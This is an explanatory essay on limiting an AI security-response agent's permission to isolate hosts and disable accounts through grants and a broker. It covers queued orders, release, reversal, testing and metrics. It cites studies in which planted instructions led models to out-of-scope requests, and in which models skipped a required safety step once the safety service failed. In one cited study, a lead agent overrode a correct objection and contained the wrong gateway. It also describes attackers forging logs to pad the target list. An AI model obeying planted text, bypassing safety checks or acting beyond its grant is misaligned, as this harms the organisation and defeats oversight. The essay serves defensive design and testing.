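The invented company could use a reservation of a few seconds between the issuer and the broker, and make the check the broker's last step before sending the order. This doesn't cover the time an order spends inside Defender, so the broker can also notify whoever revokes a grant of the orders it has already sent. The analyst who withdraws the verdict on WS-140 then learns at once that an isolation is under way and can reverse it.

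### An order for a host that is offline

The gap can last for hours if the host isn't connected. Suppose WS-201 is a laptop, and its owner closes it just before the issuer adds the laptop to the grant at 10:22. The agent requests the isolation, the request passes the permission test, and Defender accepts the order but can't deliver it. The grant expires at 11:00. That afternoon, a technician removes the malicious program while the laptop is still off the network, and an analyst closes the incident. At 8:30 the next morning, the owner opens the laptop at home. If the order is still pending, it cuts off a clean machine after the security team has stopped watching the incident.

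| Condition | At 10:22 | At 8:30 the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Live | Expired |
| Premises | The program is on the laptop | The technician has removed it |
| Dependencies | Complete | Complete |
| Binding | Isolate WS-201 | Isolate WS-201 |
| Eligibility | Incident open | Incident closed |

Three of the five conditions have failed, but the order still names the right action and machine, so it would pass a check of the target alone. One of the OpenClaw advisories describes nearly the same fault. The product ran a pending action on a connected machine after the owner had tightened the policy. The fix checks the policy when the product delivers the action, but Santos-Grueiro notes that this is still a step before the machine carries it out.

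Microsoft's reference page for the release call doesn't give the length of time an order waits for an offline machine, so the company has to find out by trying it. The safest design is for the broker to send no orders to offline machines. It would instead tell the agent to ask again when the machine is back online, and the new request would have to pass the test at that time.

But dropping every waiting order would help an attacker who can switch off a machine they control until the grant expires. If nobody had cleaned WS-201, the company would want to isolate it the moment it came back, even a week later. When a grant ends, the issuer should show an analyst every containment that hasn't happened. The analyst either drops each one or approves a separate grant for that action on that laptop alone, valid for perhaps seven days. The incident should stay open until then. The malicious program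 would still have a connection for the few seconds between the laptop's return and its isolation. A waiting order inside Defender might avoid this.

### Releasing what the agent has contained

When the grant expires at 11:00, the agent can take no new actions, but WS-112 and WS-140 stay isolated and j.ortiz's old password stays invalid. The agent also loses any permission it had to correct its own mistakes, so the company has to decide in advance who may release a host.

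The agent itself could have a separate permission to release hosts. That would be the fastest way to correct an error, but it is also the permission an attacker on WS-140 would most want the agent to have. A planted note saying that the machine has passed inspection might be enough to get it back onto the network. The company can't separate the two permissions in Defender, because according to Microsoft releasing a machine requires the same Machine.Isolate permission as isolating it. The broker therefore has to treat them as different actions. The issuer should add "release" for a host only after an analyst has withdrawn the verdict that put it on the list, and never because of records from the host, which an attacker may control. Releases also shouldn't count toward the limit of six actions, or an agent that had used all six couldn't correct any of them.

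Automatic release at a set time, say after four hours, limits how long a wrong isolation lasts, even if the whole team forgets about it. An attacker can defeat it by waiting, because a malicious program that starts with the machine will still be there after four hours. The attacker may also know the period from an earlier incident. A timer therefore makes sense where the evidence was weak, but not for FS-03 after a confirmed intrusion. After an emergency override that isolated 140 sales workstations, for example, an analyst could set a timer for the machines that fail the admission rule instead of releasing them one by one.

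Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* describes release by a person. An analyst deals with the threat, finishes the investigation, and then releases the device or re-enables the user from the incident page or a central list of actions. A person can judge whether the machine is clean, but people are slow, and an attacker can exploit this by padding the list so that dozens of healthy machines wait for the same two analysts. The attacker can also phone the help desk, pose as the employee who uses WS-112 and complain that a deadline is approaching. The analyst should call back on the number in the staff directory and look at the evidence before releasing anything.

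For most hosts, a person should decide when to end the isolation, and a timer should only remind them to do so. At a set time, the issuer would send an analyst the list of hosts that are still isolated, and nobody could close the incident until each of those hosts had a named person responsible for it. The analyst's decision then becomes a new grant with a single pair, such as releasing WS-112, so the release goes through the same checks and log as the isolation.

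Undoing an action may also take longer than ordering it. Microsoft says that SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise a re-enabled account, and Exchange takes 35 to 40. If the agent wrongly disables the finance director's account for one minute, the director may lose email for more than half an hour. An isolated machine that sends all its traffic through a VPN, an encrypted connection to the company network, can't reach Defender's cloud service. Presumably a release order can't reach the machine either, so somebody has to go to it and release it by hand.

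### Planning the reversal before the action

SENTINEL-RL, the response system by Vallabhaneni and colleagues, requires the agent to write a reversal script for every action it proposes. The script goes into the incident ticket, and an analyst can run it with one click. The agent must therefore work out how to undo an action before taking it, while an analyst can still refuse.

Vallabhaneni and colleagues sort actions into reversible ones, such as quarantining a mailbox, and irreversible ones, such as disconnecting a host. Irreversible actions need a person's approval. A single call to Defender undoes an isolation, so the label "irreversible" fits the consequences better than the command, since reconnecting FS-03 doesn't restore the afternoon of work people lost. They evaluated speed and detection but not whether the reversal scripts work.

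| Action | Reversal | What doesn't come back |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a host | Release it | Interrupted transfers, missed work |
| End an account's sessions | The user signs in again | Unsaved work in the open session |
| Reset a password | Issue another new password | The old password |
| Disable a person's account | Re-enable it | The time until every service recognises it |
| Disable svc-backup | Re-enable it | The backups it missed |

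An undo script written by a language model is dangerous because the model has read text from the attacker, and the analyst who clicks the button runs the script, possibly with more rights than the agent had. Containment uses few enough actions that the company can write the reversals itself, as in the table, and let the broker fill in the identifier.

A reversal that works correctly can still leave a host or account in the wrong state. If svc-backup was disabled before the incident, re-enabling it would open an account that somebody had closed on purpose. The broker should therefore record the state of each host or account before it acts, along with every incident that still requires the containment. If incidents 4417 and 4390 both require isolating WS-140, ending one shouldn't reconnect the machine while the other is open.

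These records are most useful when the company suspects the agent. The broker can then list everything response-agent-2 did under any grant, along with how to reverse each action, but it shouldn't run all the reversals at once. If an attacker took over the agent at 10:30, the agent may still have had good reason to isolate WS-112 at 10:05. Reconnecting that machine automatically would give the attacker access again to the first computer in the intrusion.

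## Testing the limit and measuring its cost

A company that has built an issuer and a broker needs to know whether they stop the requests they should and how often they delay a correct response. Hagverdiyev's experiment provides the most direct evidence on the first question. It compared broad and narrow credentials on requests that language models had made.

### One request under four credentials

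Running an agent once with a broad token and once with a narrow one can give a misleading comparison, because the model's actions vary between runs. The agent may try to delete a file in the first run and only try to read it in the second. The narrow token then looks safer, although there was no deletion to block.

Hagverdiyev's method, paired replay, removes this problem. The model reads text with a planted instruction and chooses one request. The software saves the request, resets the test system to its earlier state, and submits the same request under each of four credentials in turn. One, a broad token, allowed any action on any target. The other three allowed only listed actions and targets. They were a signed token, the same token tied to its holder with DPoP, and a version in which a separate program, Open Policy Agent, decided whether to allow the request.

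The 128 scenarios involved files, calendars, mail and payments. Five small models, with three to eight billion parameters, ran each scenario ten times. In one scenario, the task was to read inventory.csv, and the planted text included an instruction to read payroll.csv as well. The model requested payroll.csv, and the request succeeded with the broad token but failed with the three scoped credentials. Reading files was a permitted action, so only the list of targets blocked the request. The same would be true if an agent with permission to isolate WS-140 tried to isolate a healthy server.

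| Model | Out-of-scope requests | Executed with the broad token | Share of all valid decisions | Executed with any scoped credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 522 | 484 | 37.8% | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 629 | 465 | 36.7% | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 636 | 454 | 35.5% | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 154 | 133 | 10.4% | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 113 | 113 | 8.9% | 0 |
| Total | 2,054 | 1,649 | 25.9% | 0 |

The remaining 405 out-of-scope requests failed even with the broad token, for example because a model asked for a calendar that didn't exist. Hagverdiyev warns against crediting the scoped credentials with stopping those requests.

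The median request time, depending on the model, was 2.00 to 2.10 milliseconds with the broad token, 1.85 to 2.03 with the scoped token, 1.31 to 1.76 with DPoP and 14.41 to 24.42 with Open Policy Agent. The lower DPoP times are not evidence that DPoP makes requests faster, because that version checked the scope before the proof and could refuse a bad request early, and a refused request takes a different amount of work from a successful one. The figures exclude the time to issue a credential. All of these times are too short to matter for containment.

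A working check should produce these zeros, as Hagverdiyev acknowledges. The scoped credentials also never refused a permitted request in 2,463 attempts after the models had read the planted text, because the researchers had written the correct scope for every task in advance. A company that draws up its list during an incident can't expect the credentials to allow every legitimate request.

The main experiment also did not measure whether the models finished their tasks, and doing nothing after a refusal counted as a safe continuation. A small extension with six AgentDojo tasks measured completion, but the model finished only 5 of 24 attacked runs with the broad token and 6 of 24 with the scoped one, too few to judge how much the limit hinders task completion. Hagverdiyev also tried two newer commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3. Neither made an out-of-scope request in more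 than 230 valid decisions each, so those runs provide no evidence about the credentials.

### Seven tests for a response agent

The 405 failed requests matter for a company's own tests too, because the broker's refusal to isolate a machine doesn't show that the limit works if Defender couldn't have isolated that machine anyway. The company should therefore set aside a few spare workstations and accounts, confirm that each action works on them with a broad credential, and only then repeat the requests through the broker.

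Suppose the security team opens a practice incident whose grant lists the workstation TEST-1 and permits a password reset for the account test.user. TEST-2 is a spare machine outside the grant.

| Test | Expected result | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ask to isolate TEST-2 | The broker refuses because the target isn't listed | Defender records an order for TEST-2 |
| Ask to disable test.user | The broker refuses because the grant allows only a reset | test.user can't sign in |
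| Send a copy of the grant from another computer, without the agent's private key | The broker refuses because the proof is missing or wrong | TEST-1 loses its connection |
| Cause 80 harmless contacts, then run a flagged test program on TEST-2 after a sign-in from TEST-1 | The issuer adds TEST-2 and the test account that signed in, but none of the 80 | A healthy entity gets onto the list, or TEST-2 doesn't |
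| Revoke the grant while an isolation is in progress | No order leaves the broker afterwards, and the analyst learns of any that had already left | An order leaves late, or nobody hears about an earlier one |
| Disconnect the issuer | The broker refuses new requests, at the latest when its last status message expires, and the agent alerts a person | Containment continues after that time |
| Call Defender directly from the agent's server | The network blocks the call | Defender's record contains an isolation that is missing from the broker's log |

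The team should check the result in Defender and the directory, because a faulty broker may log a refusal and still send the order. The team also needs the broker's reason for each refusal, because if the grant had expired before the first test, the broker would refuse to isolate TEST-2 whether or not it checked the target.

*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) describes a security system whose agents investigate an attack and can request a network block. Of 18 trials against a simulated ransomware attack, 13 ended with a block that contained it. In four of the other five, the software rejected a malformed report, and in the fifth the agent decided not to act. All five left the attacker connected, but because the reasons are known, developers can work on the prompt or parser for the first four and examine the evidence or the model's reasoning for the last.

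Hagverdiyev's list of DPoP checks is a good start for testing the copied credential. It covers a stolen token used without its key, a proof made with the wrong key, a repeated proof, and proofs made for a different address, method or token. The implementation passed all of them.

### Testing a padded incident

Padding needs a separate version of the test for each way a host or account can get onto the list, and there is little published work to copy. The closest is *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* (Addington, 2026), which tests Agent-Lock, a program that checks a response agent's actions against fixed rules. Addington wrote 50 artificial incidents and ran each five times. Ten of the incidents contained planted instructions, and five contained forged logs implicating the company's own machines.

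On those 15 incidents, an agent based on GPT-4 without the checks took a destructive or incorrect action in 22% of cases. With Agent-Lock, it took none. The checks added 54 milliseconds on average and wrongly blocked 6% of valid actions. The paper reports the results for forged logs and planted instructions together, so the result for forged logs alone is unknown, and five examples would be a weak test even if it were reported separately.

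PocketAgents requires every target in a report to appear in the data the agent retrieved. Barbieri and colleagues checked this only after the trials, so the rule didn't block anything. Enforcing it in software wouldn't stop padding, because padding makes healthy machines appear in that data. Barbieri and colleagues accept that an attacker can change which entities look suspicious. The company's test should therefore compare the issuer's list with a list of the machines that the testers actually took over.

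### Revocation and failures

The result of a revocation test depends on when the team revokes the grant. In a test of *Nexus* (2026), software for running agents across cloud systems and devices, an agent had to read a file and then write one. The researchers withdrew its permission while the read was waiting. In all six runs, the read finished and the system refused the later write. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the general reason the read could finish: revoking a sender's credential doesn't cancel a request that the service has already received.

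The team should revoke the practice grant at three points: before the broker's check, between the check and the order, and after Defender has accepted the order. The second revocation tests whether the broker makes the check its last step before the order, as commit-time authorization requires. The third probably won't stop the isolation, but it tests whether the analyst hears that the isolation went ahead.

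Revocation is also only one way for permission to become outdated. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven, including expiry, a narrower scope, a new version of the permission and an unreachable authorization service. In 112 scripted cases, a system that relied on the permission from the start of the session refused none of the actions whose permission was outdated. The same system with a fresh check before each action refused all of them, and it let work continue when the permission was still valid. A company should test for this as well, because a broker that refuses everything would pass most of the tests in the table.

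There is less evidence about orders that wait in a queue. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a gateway rejected an outdated authorization, but the researchers presented it directly instead of queuing it. The company can test a queued order by switching TEST-1 off, requesting its isolation, closing the incident, and switching the machine on again the next day.

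Scripted requests are enough to test the broker, but the last two tests in the table also need the real agent. An agent that can't get past a failed component may look for another way to finish its task. Ma and colleagues gave four models tasks that required a safety step, such as scanning a file before uploading it, and made the first three calls to the safety service fail. With no planted instruction and no enforcement, Qwen Plus went ahead without the safety step in 75.0% of runs, GPT-4o mini in 57.1% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 47.2%. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed the requested task in all 36 runs, so measuring only completion would have missed the problem.

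When the team disconnects the issuer, it should leave the response agent running and watch whether the agent looks for a way around the broker. The team should also test the network block and the removal of old tokens separately, since either can hide a fault in the other.

The wording of a refusal affects how much useful work the agent does afterwards. DeepSeek Flash safely completed 28 of 36 tasks when the system only blocked unsafe steps, and 35 of 35 when the system also explained how to proceed. GPT-4o mini improved from 9 of 35 to 21 of 33, though Ma and colleagues report that the uncertainty range for this model includes no improvement. An error that tells the response agent to request an extension is likely to work better than a bare refusal.

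### Three measures

Passing these tests doesn't show that the list is any good. For that, the company needs to compare the list with what the attacker really controlled:

```
coverage       = compromised entities on the list / all compromised entities
excess         = healthy entities on the list / all entities on the list
extension time = time when the new version takes effect - time of the request
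```

Investigators may never find every machine compromised in a real incident, which would make coverage look better than it was. An exercise avoids this problem because the people playing the attacker know exactly which machines they took over.

Suppose the company saves the logs of five exercises and runs two admission rules on them. The strict rule is the one from incident 4417, which requires a malicious program. The looser rule also admits any host that somebody signed in to from a listed host, and the account used, even if no malicious program ran there. Both rules run on the same logs, a form of paired replay, so any difference in the results must come from the rules. The counts leave out budgets and approvals, and the numbers in brackets are counts of healthy entities.

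| Exercise | Compromised | Listed by the strict rule | Listed by the looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware on workstations | 6 | 6 (0) | 10 (4) |
| Stolen password, mail read from home | 1 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Attacker using ordinary administration tools | 6 | 3 (0) | 13 (7) |
| Ransomware | 12 | 11 (0) | 30 (18) |
| False alarm | 0 | 2 (2) | 7 (7) |
| Total | 25 | 22 (2) | 60 (36) |

```
strict rule:  coverage = 20 / 25 = 80%    excess =  2 / 22 =  9%
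looser rule:  coverage = 24 / 25 = 96%    excess = 36 / 60 = 60%
```

The looser rule finds four more compromised entities and adds 34 more healthy ones. Three of the four come from the exercise with administration tools, where the strict rule misses half of what the attacker controls. A company that often faces attackers who use these tools might accept some extra healthy entities, or have an analyst review those incidents early. Neither rule helps with the stolen password, because the attacker never touched a company machine. The totals also depend heavily on the ransomware exercise, so the company should look at each row. Similarly, a single address accounted for all 36 correct blocks in the test by Koutidis and colleagues.

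Excess measures how much harm a mistaken or hijacked agent could do. The company has to count actual wrong isolations separately, because a healthy machine can be on the list without being taken offline. In Barnes's simulation, each of the four models took 42 to 44 wrong containment actions for every 100 correct ones.

For the third measure, suppose the exercises with the strict rule produced 12 extension requests. The issuer approved seven within its budget in 15 seconds each, and analysts approved the other five after 4, 6, 8, 12 and 31 minutes. The median for all 12 is 15 seconds, which makes the delay look trivial, but the median for the five that needed an analyst is 8 minutes. The company should report those five separately, along with any request that nobody answered, because the limit is most likely to let an attacker get away while the agent waits for a person.

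The looser rule could shorten some of these delays by admitting entities that would otherwise need an analyst. But the healthy entities it admits also use up the budget, so the next compromised workstation may still have to wait for an analyst.

### Scoring the agent's choice of targets

The agent can choose badly even from a correct list, so it needs a separate score. Cai, DeStefano and colleagues (2026) propose a format for one in *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities*. Their benchmark, SOC-bench, is based on the ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline company. In its containment task, an AI system may submit a report every 30 minutes with its actions, targets and reasons. The targets go into separate fields for hosts, IP addresses, subnets, user accounts, user groups, services and anything else.

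The report can earn 20 points for the actions, 40 for the targets (20 if they are partly correct) and 40 for the reasoning. It loses 20 points for each part that is missing or mostly wrong. Cai and colleagues have published a design but no results, so nobody yet knows how well current systems would do.

The target fields suit an exercise because software can compare them with the correct answer, entry by entry. The points are less suitable because an agent can get the same score for missing a target as for adding a wrong one. Suppose the right response is to isolate WS-112 and WS-140 and reset j.ortiz. An agent that omits WS-140 leaves an attacker connected, and an agent that names all three targets but adds the healthy server FS-09 causes an outage, yet both get 20 points for their targets. The company should use the fields but calculate coverage and excess from them instead of points, as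 it does for the list.

Cai and colleagues also keep actions and targets in separate lists. Their example report isolates two workstations and blocks some outgoing traffic from a server, but its hosts field lists all three machines without showing which action applies to each. A scorer would have to work out the matches from the text. An exercise should record each action with its target, as the grant does, and take these pairs from the orders the products carried out.

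A single overall score can hide the errors that matter most. In Barnes's simulation, DeepSeek 3.2 earned the highest overall score of the four models even though it took containment action against at least one wrong target in 65% of its scenarios. The scoring capped the penalty for wrong actions and did not penalize failing to contain the attacker.

### What the limit can't prevent

Even if every test passes, the agent can still take a permitted action that does harm. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a simulated incident in which one agent correctly identified the gateway vpn-gw-2 as compromised, but the agent in charge contained vpn-gw-1. The first agent objected and cited the evidence, but the agent in charge refused to change the target. If a grant listed both gateways, the broker would forward the order to contain the wrong one.

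Other checks can catch some of these mistakes. The system by Vallabhaneni and colleagues tests each containment action on a simulated copy of the network first, partly to avoid isolating the only DNS server. Addington proposes blocking any series of actions that would cut off the security team's monitoring or the sign-in system, but the published experiments don't test this. Both checks depend on an accurate map of the network, and neither can detect that vpn-gw-1 is the wrong machine.

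The list itself may be wrong. The seven tests include staged padding, but an attacker may find a route that the testers didn't think of, or the endpoint product may misclassify a program. In either case, the broker enforces the incorrect list. *Airlock* (2026), a system for containing compromised agents within a group of agents, similarly depends on the suspects named in the alert. Regular exercises can show how often a company's list is wrong, but can't correct it during an attack.

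Finally, an attacker may take over the issuer or the broker. Someone who controls the issuer can sign a grant for all 4,000 hosts, and the broker will accept it. Someone who controls the broker doesn't need a grant. The published tests don't cover these takeovers. Hagverdiyev assumes that the service checking the credentials is honest, and Barbieri and colleagues assume that nobody has altered the software that validates reports. A separate program can rerun the admission rule on the original logs and raise an alarm if the issuer's list contains an entity that neither the rule nor a named analyst approved. It would detect a forged list, though perhaps only after the agent had acted on it. If the broker is compromised, only the products' own limits can still restrict the attacker.
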